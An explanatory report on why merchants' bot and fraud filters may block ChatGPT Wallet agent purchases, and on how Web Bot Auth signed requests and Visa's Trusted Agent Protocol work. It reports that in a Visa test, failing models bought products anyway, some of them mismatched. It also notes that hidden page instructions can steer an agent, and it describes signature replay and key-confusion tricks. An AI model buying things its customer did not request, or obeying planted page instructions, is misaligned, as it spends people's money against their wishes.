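# How Merchants' Bot and Fraud Filters Can Block ChatGPT Wallet Purchases

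## How a ChatGPT Wallet purchase works and where it can be stopped

ChatGPT Wallet is a payment feature of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. It lets an AI agent pay for something a person has asked it to buy. An AI agent is software that can carry out a task by browsing websites, filling in forms and pressing buttons. The person adds a card once and approves each purchase. The agent then pays with a payment token, a number the card network issues to replace the real card number. OpenAI launched the feature on November 13, 2026, in partnership with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026).

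ChatGPT Wallet currently works only through dots, OpenAI's personal AI agents, although the company also describes it as a way for agents in ChatGPT Work and Codex to pay. Customers must be in the United States, be at least 18, subscribe to ChatGPT Pro and hold an eligible US-issued card (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*). These conditions exclude the great majority of ChatGPT's weekly users, who number 1.2 billion by OpenAI's count. OpenAI said it was starting small to learn from real use.

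Wallet is OpenAI's second attempt at shopping. The company wound down an earlier feature, Instant Checkout, earlier in 2026, according to *OpenAI Introduces ChatGPT Wallet to Let AI Agents Make Purchases* (2026), Deccan Chronicle's reprint of Bloomberg's account. With Instant Checkout, ChatGPT sent order details directly to the merchant's back-end systems through a shared protocol, and the merchant accepted or declined the order, according to the marketing trade site PPC Land. Merchants had to connect to that protocol first, so they knew such orders were coming. Wallet needs no such connection, which OpenAI presents as an advantage because businesses can take the payment with the systems they already have. But without that connection, the agent arrives at the shop's public website like any other visitor and meets whatever defenses the merchant has put there.

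### The warning at launch

On launch day, OpenAI wrote that websites "need to ensure agents are not inadvertently blocked" and that payment and risk systems need to recognize agents' legitimate purchases. Constantin explained that risk systems can flag these purchases as fraud, which leads to declines or cancellations. In *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*, Pogorelec (2026) gave the same account and added that merchants will have to do most of the adjusting, since shops that set up defenses against automated checkout must now let some bots through and keep others out.

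The three publications amount to one source, because both reporters attribute the warning to OpenAI and neither describes trying a purchase. OpenAI gave no rejection rate, so the warning is evidence that such failures happen or are likely to happen, but not of how often. It deserves some weight because a company gains little by telling customers on launch day that its product may fail at checkout. It also calls for some caution, because OpenAI wants merchants to open their sites to its agents and published a playbook for businesses the same day to that end. The word "inadvertently" implies that the block is the merchant's mistake, but some merchants may think the filter is working as intended.

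In the three weeks after launch, nobody appears to have published a rejection rate for ChatGPT Wallet, a user test of it, or a merchant's statement about Wallet orders. The published figures cover shopping agents in general, and each measures something other than a rejection rate.

A Human Forward test of 200 websites found that about half of large retailers and popular brands do not let AI assistants complete a purchase, according to *美国AI代理购物迎“黑五”大考* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) that summarizes coverage by The Next Web. The reported figure does not separate shops that refuse agents on purpose from shops whose filters block them by accident, and OpenAI's warning is only about accidental blocks. The same article describes a Visa test that gave 22 models from 12 laboratories 15 shopping tasks. The models failed in 42.8% of runs, and in 54% of those failures they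 chose something to buy anyway, sometimes a product that did not match the request. The test stopped short of real payment, and its failures were shopping errors that did not involve merchants' filters.

Sales figures are even weaker evidence of how often purchases are blocked. Agents completed 0.4% of online orders worldwide, and 0.2% by value, according to 凤凰网. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) cited a New York Times report that Stripe, which processes card payments for merchants, recorded $20 million in orders from agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday. That was roughly 0.05% of the $40 billion in total payments Stripe had processed over the same days a year earlier. Blocked purchases would lower these figures, but so would customers never trying to buy through an agent, and Stripe's head of economic research pointed out that the technology was three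 months old.

### One purchase, step by step

Four parties handle an ordinary online card payment. The merchant sells the goods. The payment provider, a company such as Stripe or Adyen, takes the card details at checkout and submits the charge for the merchant. The card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, carries the request to the issuer, the bank or company that gave the customer the card. The issuer approves or declines the charge, and its answer returns along the same path in a second or two. American Express is often both the network and the issuer. ChatGPT Wallet keeps all four parties and adds OpenAI and its agent on the customer's side.

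Suppose a customer who has already added a Visa card to the Wallet, a one-time setup, asks the dot to find and buy a coffee grinder from a mid-sized kitchen shop. The dot must visit the shop's website, choose a grinder and advance the order until there is a total to approve. No payment has taken place at this stage, and the dot appears to the shop as a visitor with a cart.

The customer then reviews the items, the total and the card to be charged. If all three look right, the customer approves the purchase with a security check such as Face ID or a fingerprint scan. Wallet requires this check for every purchase. Each approval also creates an approval record, which is stored as evidence of what the customer allowed the agent to buy.

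The card network issues the payment token only after the approval. The token has its own card number, security code and expiry date, so the dot can use it to pay through a normal checkout form on the shop's site. The shop's payment provider submits the charge, the network matches the token to the real card, and the issuer decides whether to approve the charge. An approved charge appears on the customer's own Visa account. OpenAI told the press that neither the dot nor the shop ever sees the real card details.

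From there the purchase proceeds like any other. The shop still controls pricing, delivery, returns and customer service. The customer still gets the card's rewards and its protections for eligible disputes, such as those over a defective item.

*OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) reports that OpenAI expects customers eventually to let dots buy things without asking each time, within limits on spending, product categories or time periods that the customers approve in advance. *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (Wagman, 2026) argues that approval of each purchase should go, because an agent that needs it is only a faster checkout button. Dropping this step would also make a wrongly blocked order a bigger problem for the customer. Today, if the shop blocks the dot soon after the customer approves the purchase on their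 phone, the customer can go to the site and buy the grinder themselves. A customer who approved the purchase a week earlier may not find out about the block until the grinder fails to arrive.

### Four places where the purchase can fail

A purchase that the customer wants and has approved, or is about to approve, can still fail at four points. In the usual order they are:

1. The bot filter. This is software in front of the shop's website that judges whether a visit is automated and then allows it, challenges it (with a puzzle, for instance) or blocks it. Merchants run such filters against abusive automation: bots that test stolen cards, take over customers' accounts or hoard scarce stock. A dot is automated too. If the filter blocks it, the shop never receives an order, and its sales records may show nothing at all.

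2. The merchant's fraud filter. Once there is an order, a second kind of software scores it for fraud risk and approves it, declines it or sends it for review. The merchant may run it before or after the issuer has answered. In a product that Pincovski (2026), in *Spreedly adds Riskified fraud checks for AI agent orders*, described four days after Wallet's launch, the check comes before: merchants that route their payments through the platform Spreedly can add a decision by the fraud firm Riskified as a step ahead of processing. An order that fails there never reaches the issuer. When the order was legitimate, the result is a false decline.

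3. The issuer's decision. The issuer sees a request for a charge and applies its own rules, which cover the account's credit or balance as well as signs of fraud. The customer's fingerprint does not bind it. A shop that is glad to have the order can still lose it here.

4. Review after the order is placed. The customer may already have a confirmation email when the merchant's staff or software takes another look, finds the order suspicious and cancels it. If the shop has not yet collected the money, the pending charge disappears from the customer's account after some days; otherwise the shop has to refund it.

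OpenAI's warning about unintended blocks, declines and cancellations covers most of these checks. The bot filter causes the unintended blocks, the fraud filter or the issuer causes the declines, and the later review causes most of the cancellations. OpenAI is working with the fraud specialists Forter, Riskified, Sardine and Signifyd and the payment providers Adyen, Checkout.com and Stripe, which run some of these checks. But each merchant sets its own rules. Riskified's product, for example, includes a tool that lets merchants write policies for orders from agents, so a decline at the fraud filter may be a deliberate choice rather than a scoring error. Some companies ban agents outright.

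The checks also decline more payments when people shop most. In Spreedly's transaction data, declines for suspected fraud ran 31% higher per day over the long Thanksgiving weekend of 2025 than on a typical November day, while payment attempts rose by only 20%. The data cover shoppers of all kinds, and some of the increase is presumably real fraud, so they don't show that agents fare worse than people. OpenAI released Wallet two weeks before the same weekend the following year.

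It can be hard to tell from the outside which check stopped a purchase. Meta's agent, Muse, tried to buy windshield wipers from the car-parts chain AutoZone but failed, and after a 17-hour wait it suggested that the user order from Amazon instead, according to 凤凰网. The report doesn't give a cause, which could have been a bot filter, a held order or a mistake by the agent. Measuring Wallet's rejection rate would require separating these cases, which probably takes records from the merchant, the payment provider and OpenAI.

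The payment token helps with only part of the list. Pogorelec notes that the tokens work with existing checkout flows but that the risk engines in front of those flows may still decline a purchase. The token doesn't help with the bot filter, partly because it is issued too late. The network issues it after the customer approves an order with a total. By then the dot has normally loaded the shop's front page, run a search, opened a product page and filled a cart, and the filter can block it at any of those requests.

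Even once the token exists, it does little to get the dot past the bot filter. When the dot returns to pay, the filter checks the visit before the page with the payment form loads, so a blocked visitor does not get the form. The filter uses signals such as where the request comes from and how the browser behaves, not the card number. On many sites the number would not reach the filter anyway, because the payment provider's card fields send it directly to the provider's servers. A valid token is good evidence that a card network has agreed to let a substitute number stand in for a real card, but the filter determines whether a visitor may use the website, which requires evidence about the visitor.

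## How bot filters judge a visit to a shop

A bot filter often has to make its first decision before the shop's front page has loaded. It uses technical details that come with every visit and arrive in a fairly fixed order.

### What the filter receives

Bot filters first check the network address of the machine making the request. Commercial databases record which addresses belong to homes, which belong to data centers and which have a history of abuse. Most shoppers come from home or mobile addresses, so a data-center address counts against a visitor. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which six AI agents visited purpose-built websites early that year. One was ChatGPT Agent, a cloud-based OpenAI product that came before the dots. It always arrived through the infrastructure of Cloudflare, a company that delivers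 and protects websites. The study's database classed 88% of the agent's addresses as hosting and 14% as abusive.

A filter can also check how the browser sets up its encrypted connection. Before any page loads, the browser sends the server a list of the encryption methods it supports. Different software sends different lists, so a filter can reduce the list to a short code and compare it with the codes of known browsers and tools. ChatGPT Agent's code matched no other tool in the test, so the researchers could identify the agent by that code alone.

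The request also includes a user agent, a line of text that declares which browser or bot sent it. OpenAI documents the name ChatGPT-User for dots and ChatGPT's other agent features, according to Digital Matters' *AI Shopping Agents Are Getting Blocked* (2026). A name is easy to copy, so filters check it against other evidence, and some operators now back it with a cryptographic signature on the request.

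Once the page loads, a script can read the browser's characteristics, such as screen size, installed fonts and number of processor cores. Home computers vary widely, while cloud agents tend to run on identical machines. Fayolle and colleagues found that ChatGPT Agent reported a screen of 1280 by 960 pixels and 13 processor cores, and *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) recorded the same unusual combination.

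Filters take longest to collect data on the pace and pattern of a visitor's actions. People move the mouse in continuous curves and hold down keys for uneven lengths of time. Wang and colleagues recorded seven agents whose pointers appeared on each button without crossing the page, and several of the agents pasted text into a form all at once. A filter can also measure how many pages a visitor requests per minute and how directly the visitor goes to the checkout.

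### From signals to a score, and from a score to a response

Most of these signals are weak evidence on their own. Fayolle and colleagues trained a classifier on four fifths of 1,370 recorded visits, then tested whether it could identify the source of the rest as a person, a particular AI agent or an ordinary automation tool. It was right 59.6% of the time using only the network address, 45.4% using only the connection code, 93.1% using browser characteristics and 99.3% using all three.

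Commercial filters combine signals in a similar way, though vendors keep the details private. According to *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026), Cloudflare's filter combines known fingerprints, checks that run in the visitor's browser and machine-learning models into a bot score, which estimates how likely a request is to be automated. Contradictory signals also raise suspicion. For example, ChatGPT Agent sometimes reported that it was running on a Mac but used the Windows keyboard shortcut for pasting.

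The merchant, or the vendor on the merchant's behalf, decides which response goes with which score:

- Allow the visit. The visitor notices nothing.
- Rate-limit it. The site serves a set number of requests per minute and rejects the rest for a while.
- Challenge it. The visitor may get a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that people find easy and programs find hard, or a check that runs silently in the background. Some sites make the visitor's computer solve a calculation, which costs one shopper almost nothing but adds up for someone sending millions of requests.
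- Block it, usually with an error page.

Merchants like challenges because a wrongly suspected person can pass one in seconds, but a challenge can stop an agent as completely as a block. When ChatGPT Agent met Turnstile, Cloudflare's background check, the check neither refused it nor finished, so the agent stayed on a verification page. Fayolle and colleagues attribute this to details in the agent's requests. A customer waiting for the agent to buy a grinder would learn only that it was taking a long time.

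### The abuse behind the filters

Shops bought these filters to stop fraud and unwanted automated traffic. In card testing, a thief places small orders with stolen card numbers to find out which cards still work, and the shop is left with fees and chargebacks, which are payments reversed after cardholders dispute them. Account takeover often starts with software that tries passwords leaked from other websites until some open customers' accounts, giving access to any cards saved there. Hoarding bots buy sneakers or concert tickets as soon as they go on sale, for resale at a higher price. Scrapers copy prices and product pages in bulk. Scraping attempts made up a median of almost 20% of traffic in 2025, nearly double the rate in 2022, according to MediaPost's *Human Traffic Slows, Automation Grows 8 Times Faster*.

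An authorized shopping agent does innocent versions of the same things.

| Abuse | Typical pattern | What an authorized agent might do |
|---|---|---|
| Card testing | Instant form filling, with card numbers the shop has never received before | Fill in the payment form at once, with a newly issued payment token |
| Account takeover | Logins from an unfamiliar machine in a data center | Log in to the customer's account from the operator's cloud |
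| Stock hoarding | Straight to one product and then the checkout, seconds after release | Buy an item as soon as it is back in stock, as the customer asked |
| Scraping | Many product pages in quick succession | Compare a dozen grinders before choosing one |

Agents also visit the parts of a shop that merchants guard most closely. *CISOs Guide AI and Agentic Traffic*, from HUMAN Security, which sells bot detection, reports that 77% of agent traffic went to product search, 8.8% to account pages, 5% to login and 2.3% to checkout.

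For years the overlap hardly mattered, because few honest customers used software to shop for them. Merchants could generally treat automated traffic as hostile and seldom lose a sale. HUMAN Security now argues that traffic that might once have raised alarms is becoming common, so merchants need another way to tell which bots are a threat. The company sells tools for this, but its argument is supported by the fact that blocking all bots loses more sales as more customers shop through software.

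### A worked example: 10,000 checkout sessions

Suppose a shop's checkout receives 10,000 automated sessions in a month, 9,800 from abusive bots and 200 from authorized agents (these numbers are invented). The shop's filter detects 99% of automated sessions and blocks every one it detects. It therefore stops 9,702 abusive sessions and 198 authorized ones, so only two of the authorized agents' orders go through.

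All 9,900 visits the filter blocked were automated, and 98% of them were abusive. But the filter also turned away 99% of the customers who sent an agent, so looking only at the blocked visits makes it seem better at judging intent than it is.

Loosening the filter barely helps. If it caught only 90% of automation, it would still block 180 of the 200 authorized agents, and the number of abusive sessions getting through would rise from 98 to 980. The score measures signs of automation, which both groups show, so a looser threshold lets in more of both.

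A filter can distinguish card testers from shopping agents by counting attempts, because a tester may make hundreds where an agent makes one. But agents that run in one operator's cloud may share network addresses, so a few hundred customers' separate purchases can look like hundreds of attempts by one visitor.

### How fast agent traffic is growing

How much a shop loses by blocking every bot depends on how many of the bots are working for customers. The most quoted growth figure, 7,851% in a year (roughly eightyfold), comes from HUMAN's benchmark report on 2025 and covers agents that act on websites by clicking links or filling out forms. Fortune (2026) and MediaPost both repeated it. That growth started from close to zero. Even in December 2025, such agents made up 1.7% of the AI-driven traffic HUMAN observed, as PPC Land noted, and most of the rest came from crawlers collecting training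 data.

*No Shirt, No Shoes, No Service for Bots* (Tunguz, 2026) cites HUMAN figures showing that monthly requests from agents grew 8.0-fold between August and October 2026. Meta's Muse made up 59% of agent traffic and OpenAI's agents 30%. Muse launched on September 8, so it accounts for much of the increase. If those shares are for October, agent traffic without Muse still grew about 3.3-fold.

All of these numbers cover only the websites of HUMAN Security's customers and only the agents that HUMAN recognized. HUMAN identifies agents by their behavior, their declared names and, where available, direct integration. Its count omits any agent it mistook for a person, so better detection would raise the count even if agent traffic stayed the same. Akamai, which delivers and protects websites, measures a wider category. It says AI bot traffic on its network has risen more than 300% since it began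 tracking, with training crawlers the largest group. The often-cited estimate that bots make up 54% of web traffic, which Tunguz takes from the security firm Imperva, covers bots of every kind.

If the number of authorized agents at the imaginary shop grew eightfold and abuse stayed level, the same 99% filter would block 1,584 customers' purchases a month instead of 198. A tolerable loss can therefore quickly become a large one, though eightfold growth is probably too high an estimate for checkouts, since most agent traffic is product search.

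### Accidental blocks in autumn 2026

By October 2026, people using Muse, xAI's Grok, the agent Instinct and OpenAI's dots were reporting blocks at many large websites, according to an October 17 article in The Verge quoted in Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026). Several companies confirmed that they were refusing agents on purpose. The cause is less clear at Cars.com and Amtrak, which some users said had worked with their agents before and then stopped. The Verge took this as a hint that more companies were quietly blocking agents, but a routine update to a bot filter would look the same to the user.

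Some of the blocks appear to be accidents. Neely (2026), in *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents (The Verge)*, a commentary on the same article, notes that some agents trip systems built to stop scrapers and fraud. Parvez (2026), in *Why Some Websites Are Blocking AI Agents From Accessing The Web*, includes being mistaken for a scraper among the causes, along with security concerns and manual blocks. Neither these accounts nor OpenAI's warning shows how common such accidents are. A merchant that kept a log could look up which rule stopped an agent.

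On September 30, *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) tested the home pages of 555 websites with two visitors that declared themselves automated. One was a simple program that fetches pages, and the other was a browser running without a visible window. Both could read 70.5% of the sites. The share of sites that shut them out was 8.0% for sports and venues, 29.2% for retail and 42.9% for travel, though the travel figure rests on only 35 sites. Of the 119 sites that challenged or refused a visitor, 91 sent a response that revealed which bot-management service they used. One vendor's service accounted for 61 of these, or about half of the 119.

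The census covered only home pages, but a purchase also involves pages deeper in the site. *Beyond the Landing Page* (2026) followed automated visitors to such pages. Sites refused an ordinary automated Chromium browser (Chromium is the open-source base of Chrome) on 0.2% of landing pages but on 10.4% of the next five pages. On inner pages that Cloudflare served, the rate was 21.6%. The two AI agents in the study saw no such increase, and sites refused them on at most 1.0% of the Cloudflare pages. The agents met signs of background checks on 17% to 24% of pages, more than the other visitors did, so sites often checked them and then let them continue.

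These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that filters stop most agents. The low rate on landing pages may be partly due to the sample, which covered sites where each visitor reached at least six pages and so probably left out many that block bots immediately. The visits were also crawls, with no cart or payment form, and merchants tend to guard checkout more closely than product pages. The census doesn't cover the last few pages of a purchase either. It does suggest that a fair number of shops may immediately block a dot that is trying to buy a grinder, and the crawl suggests that browsing often goes smoothly in the shops that don't.

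### Telling agents from people and from other bots

If filters could recognize shopping agents as a distinct group, merchants could at least give them separate rules. Several 2026 studies found that this is possible under laboratory conditions.

In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) first tested detectors that could label a session only as human or bot. They used recordings of people solving CAPTCHAs, 5,000 simulated bot sessions and 1,025 real sessions in which Anthropic's Claude operated a Chrome browser. Three of the detectors labeled between 30.0% and 39.1% of the agent sessions human, and a fourth labeled them all bots. When they added "agent" as a third label, the detectors identified the agents perfectly in all 30 runs.

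So with two labels, an authorized agent gets into the shop only when the filter misclassifies it. The perfect scores call for more caution because the people were solving CAPTCHAs while the agent was filling in forms and reading Wikipedia, so some of the difference may come from the tasks. The researchers also found that the signal that distinguished the agent came from the browser-automation software and had little to do with the AI's reasoning. Real abusive bots can run on the same software, and the study used simulated bots, so it can't show how well the third label would work against real ones.

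In a test closer to a shopping trip, Wang and colleagues ran seven agents, including ChatGPT Agent, 1,000 times each on a test website. The tasks were to book a flight, shop and take part in a forum, and 56 students did the same tasks. The researchers then used a classifier to identify whether a person or a specific agent was behind each session. They reported its F1 score, which combines missed detections and false alarms into one number, with 1 as a perfect result. The classifier scored 0.82 using browser characteristics alone and 0.9994 using typing, scrolling and mouse behavior.

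Behavior was less reliable on an unfamiliar task. When the researchers trained the classifier on flights and forums and tested it on shopping, the behavioral score fell to 0.74, though adding browser characteristics brought it back to 0.97. Every real shop has its own layout, so the lower scores are probably the better guide. The combined classifier also needed about a minute of activity to approach its best performance, which is more than a filter has if it decides on the first request.

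Even a small error rate can affect many shoppers. If a shop has a million human visits a month and its filter wrongly stops 0.7% of them, it blocks 7,000 visits. That percentage is the overall error rate in the best result from Fayolle and colleagues, but they tested only a few machines in a laboratory, so it is weak evidence of the false-alarm rate in a real shop. Still, a merchant with few agent orders and many human ones has an obvious reason to tune its filter to avoid blocking humans.

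Websites can identify which AI model is operating a browser from the timing and type of its actions alone. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) tested this on 14 models doing research tasks on Wikipedia and shopping tasks on Amazon. Their classifier reached F1 scores of up to 0.96 for individual models, but its performance fell to near chance when a model ran in different browser-control software from that used in training.

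None of this research measures intent. A customer and a card thief could use the same agent running on the same model, and the resulting fingerprints would be alike. Better detection lets a merchant write a rule for agents, but the merchant still needs other evidence to decide which agents to let in.

### What the vendors' defaults do

Many merchants never write such a rule and keep the product's default settings. Cloudflare's defaults matter most, since 22.7% of websites used the company's services in May 2026, by a count that Fayolle and colleagues cite. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) recounts that Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default in July 2025. That change was aimed at companies that copy content and send few visitors in return. According to Digital Matters, Cloudflare's newer defaults also block shopping agents in some cases but let them through on sites without ads.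 A merchant that has never checked these settings may be turning away orders, and Digital Matters advises organizations to test their own checkout pages.

Cloudflare's free AI-bot controls are fairly crude. Wang and colleagues switched on both of them and sent all seven agents to their test site. Only Manus, which appears in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots, failed to complete the tasks. The researchers think Cloudflare recognized Manus because it identified itself. Blocking by name mostly affects operators that are open about their agents. It can also block visits the merchant wants, because one name can cover several uses. OpenAI documents ChatGPT-User as the name for dots, but ChatGPT has also used it to fetch pages when a user asks a question. A merchant that blocked the name to keep chatbots from reading its pages might also lose orders placed by dots.

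Vendors are also building finer controls. Salesforce, whose software runs many online stores, published a guide in November 2026 that treats shopping agents as a regular part of a store's traffic. It covers the interface that lets programs query a store directly, which bots increasingly use instead of the public pages. *Salesforce Puts the Commerce API Behind the Edge* (2026) recommends that merchants start every new rule in a mode that only logs matching visits and switch it to blocking later, so they can find the 198 customers in the log before turning them away. The guide also describes a field that sorts verified bots into 17 categories. It recommends using this field to limit how often AI crawlers and AI search bots can use functions that need a lot of computing power, such as product search, without blocking the bots entirely.

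Merchants seem to be using such controls to tighten access more than to loosen it. In July 2026, HUMAN Security reported a steady trend among its customers toward stricter rules for agents, at a time when e-commerce received 42.0% of the agent traffic it observed. Cloudflare's *Building an open Agentic Internet* promotes signed requests and other credentials that would let legitimate agents in with less friction. Salesforce's categories also cover only bots with a verified identity, and agents without one are still judged by their score.

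## How an agent can identify itself with signed requests

Operators of well-behaved bots have long identified them by giving a name in the bot's user agent and publishing the network addresses the bot uses. A website can then check that a visitor using a search engine's name comes from one of that search engine's addresses.

*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes the weaknesses of both methods. Anyone can copy a name. An agent may also need to name a familiar browser in its user agent line, because some pages display properly only for browsers they recognize. When the developer Willison recorded ChatGPT Agent's requests in August 2025, the line looked like ordinary Chrome's, so a shop searching it for an OpenAI name would have found none.

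IP addresses are harder to fake, but many agents run on rented cloud machines. Both the cloud company and the agent's operator list the same addresses, and it is hard to tell which tenant is using one at a given moment. An operator can buy its own block of addresses, but that is expensive, and the block may have a bad reputation from its previous owner. Using a separate password for each website would work only with a few partners.

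Names and IP addresses don't help a merchant identify an agent that runs in the customer's own browser, because its requests carry that browser's usual name and come from the customer's home IP address.

### How Web Bot Auth works

Web Bot Auth is a protocol for signing a bot's requests so that a website can check whose key signed them, even if it has never dealt with the operator. It builds on HTTP Message Signatures, a general standard from February 2024 for signing parts of a web request. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards, is preparing the bot version. The September 2026 text, by Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google, is still a draft, so details may change.

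The protocol has four steps:

1. The operator generates a key pair. The private key makes signatures and stays secret. The public key can check those signatures but can't make them.
2. The operator publishes the public key in a key directory, a small file at a standard location on its own website.
3. For each request, the agent's software writes a short text containing the parts of the request it wants to protect, the current time and an expiry time. It signs the text with the private key and puts the signature in the request's headers, the lines of technical information that accompany every web request.
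4. The website, or a company such as Cloudflare that protects it, gets the public key from the directory. It rebuilds the text from the request it received and checks the signature against it. If anyone has altered a protected part, the texts differ and the check fails.

The website can store the public key, so it doesn't have to fetch the directory every time. A signature must cover at least the name of the website the request is for. The operator can also have it cover the page, the type of request and the data sent with the request. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours.

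These are the headers Willison recorded, broken into their parts:

| Part | Recorded value | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| `Signature-Agent` | ChatGPT's web address | Where to find the operator's key directory |
| Covered parts | `@authority`, `@method`, `@path`, `signature-agent` | The signature protects the website's name, the type of request, the page and the header above |
| `created` | 1754340838 | Signed at 20:53:58 UTC on August 4, 2025 |
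| `expires` | 1754344438 | Valid for one hour |
| `keyid` | `otMqcjr1…` | Which of the operator's keys to use |
| `nonce` | A random string | A value meant for one use only |
| `tag` | `web-bot-auth` | The protocol |
| `alg` | `ed25519` | The signing method |
| `Signature` | A long string | The signature itself |

The security vendor Castle published a copy of OpenAI's key directory from the same period. It lists a key with the same identifier, valid from January 1 to August 8, 2025.

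### One request accepted, others rejected

Suppose the dot requests the coffee grinder's page from the kitchen shop with headers like these. The shop's filter follows the `Signature-Agent` header to OpenAI's directory and finds the key. It confirms that the signature hasn't expired, then rebuilds the text from the shop's own name, the page and the other covered parts. The signature matches, so the filter treats the request as coming from OpenAI and applies the shop's rule for OpenAI's agents, which may still be to block them.

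Suppose an abusive bot copies the headers and sends them to a garden shop. The shop's filter rebuilds the signed text with the garden shop's name, so the signature doesn't match. If the bot sends the copy to the kitchen shop two hours later, the signature has expired. The bot could also point to OpenAI's directory but sign with its own key. The filter won't find that key in the directory, so it can't attribute the request to OpenAI.

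A version of the last trick can still fool a badly written filter. The bot's owner first publishes the bot's key in their own directory and visits openly, so the filter stores the key. On the next visit, the bot points to OpenAI's directory. If the filter looks up stored keys by identifier alone, it finds the bot's key, confirms that the signature matches and attributes the visit to OpenAI. OpenAI can't detect this because the filter never contacts OpenAI's directory. The draft therefore requires filters to store each key with the address it came from.

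Genuine signatures can also fail if the merchant checks them incorrectly. SeatGeek, a ticket marketplace, listed mistakes its engineers had to avoid when checking ChatGPT Agent's signatures, including leaving search terms in the page's path, adding a second pair of quotation marks around `Signature-Agent`, and assuming that the covered parts always come in the same order. Any of these changes the rebuilt text, so a genuine signature fails the check. The engineers found such errors by running real requests through Cloudflare's reference code and comparing the results.

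A format change could cause similar failures. The current draft requires a label before the address in `Signature-Agent`, but the recorded header has no label. Websites may accept the older form without the label, but they don't have to.

Meunier and Major ask websites to distinguish an invalid signature from an unverified one, which the filter lacked the information to check, perhaps because the directory was offline. They recommend passing unverified requests to the ordinary bot filter, since a failed lookup isn't evidence about the sender. If websites blocked these requests instead, an outage at OpenAI's directory could lock dots out of many shops at once.

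### Which OpenAI agents sign their requests

ChatGPT Work's cloud browser signs its requests with Web Bot Auth, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*. The signed traffic evidently includes dots, because Cloudflare labels it "dots, OpenAI". The instructions cover only the cloud browser, so an unsigned visit under another OpenAI name isn't necessarily fake.

Four services that protect or host websites check these signatures automatically:

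| Service | Name it uses for the traffic | What the merchant does to let it in |
|---|---|---|
| Akamai | ChatGPT Agent | Create a custom bot category and allow it |
| Cloudflare | "dots, OpenAI", or ChatGPT Operator in custom firewall rules | Allow it in the agent settings or write a rule |
| HUMAN | ChatGPT Agent | Turn on the rule for that name and allow it |
| Vercel | ChatGPT Agent | Nothing |

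Most of these names belong to OpenAI's earlier products. A merchant that blocked ChatGPT Agent in 2025 may now be blocking dots without having decided to. OpenAI encourages HUMAN's customers to let the verified traffic through sign-in and checkout. Pogorelec reported that OpenAI also asks websites, in its launch-day playbook, to set their protection services to recognize Web Bot Auth.

Nobody appears to have published a count of the websites that check signatures or the agents that send them. HUMAN Security's *ChatGPT Agent* describes OpenAI's agent as one of the few automated clients that identify themselves cryptographically, and Meunier and Major write that most web requests carry no signature. Probably more websites can check signatures than agents can send them, since services such as Cloudflare check them automatically for the many sites they protect. But a merchant may still have a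 rule that blocks a bot its vendor can verify.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone holding a key from OpenAI's directory signed the covered parts of the request. Since OpenAI controls the directory, the signature is good evidence that the request came from an OpenAI agent. Meunier and Major state that it doesn't show whether the operator is honest, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorized the request.

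Even if every request the agent sends to the kitchen shop's checkout has a valid signature, the shop still doesn't know whether this customer approved this grinder at this price. OpenAI signs requests for all of its customers with the same key, and the recorded headers have no field for the items or the total.

The customer's ChatGPT account may also be stolen. Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* classes access to the agent as "intermediary", meaning end users can control it. A thief who logs in to someone else's account can send out an agent with valid signatures, although Wallet's face or fingerprint check should stop the thief from paying.

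Finally, a web page can contain hidden instructions that steer an agent toward the wrong product, and the requests that follow will still carry valid signatures.

The draft gives the example of a customer's agent that works through a browser on another company's servers. Even if both the agent and the browser sign, the website can tell only that the browser forwarded a request bearing the agent's signature, not whether the agent authorized the browser to act for it. The IETF has left delegation to a future document. For now, evidence that a customer approved a purchase has to come from the payment process, through payment tokens and approval records.

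### Copied signatures and stolen keys

Someone who copies a signed request can send it again, which is called a replay. Encryption hides the headers in transit, so copying them usually requires access to a machine that handles the decrypted request, such as a proxy server. If the signature covers only the website's name, the copied signature works for any page on that site until it expires.

ChatGPT Agent's recorded signature was narrower. It lasted an hour and covered the page and the type of request, but not the request's body, which usually carries a checkout form's contents. Someone who copied a signed checkout request could therefore replace the contents and send it again within the hour. The shop can prevent this by accepting each nonce only once, which requires keeping a record of the nonces it has received. The draft lets each website decide whether to do this.

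In October 2025, Patton (2025), an engineer at Cloudflare, told an IETF mailing list that HTTP Message Signatures might not be secure enough for bots. Patton and a colleague proposed tying each signature to the encrypted connection that carries it, so a copy sent over another connection would fail. The September 2026 draft leaves this out and works only with the request, which makes it easier to deploy because a signature can pass through proxies that open new connections.

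A stolen private key is more serious than a copied signature, because the thief can sign new requests to any website in the operator's name. The protocol has no way to revoke a key. The operator can remove the key from the directory, but websites that have stored it will accept it until they refresh their copies, which can take a day in the draft's example. Short signature lifetimes, which Meunier and Major call the only faster remedy, help mainly against copied signatures, since a thief with the key can keep making new ones. Using a separate key for each agent limits the damage.

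### Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol

In October 2025 Visa introduced the Trusted Agent Protocol, which it developed with Cloudflare. The protocol adds shopping information to signed requests. Mastercard and American Express are also building on Web Bot Auth, according to Cloudflare (2025).

Under Web Bot Auth, an operator publishes its own keys, and each shop decides whether to trust that operator. Under Visa's protocol, developers register their agents with Visa, which lists approved agents' public keys in its own directory. VentureBeat reported that an approved agent then sends up to three kinds of information: what it intends to do, whether its customer already has an account with the shop, and, optionally, payment details.

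Lohe and Allen explain in *Securing agentic commerce* how the first kind works. The agent puts one tag in its signature when browsing and another when paying. Cloudflare checks the tag along with the key, the time limits and the signature. It also rejects any nonce it has seen recently, because Visa's and Mastercard's protocols both require a new one for each request.

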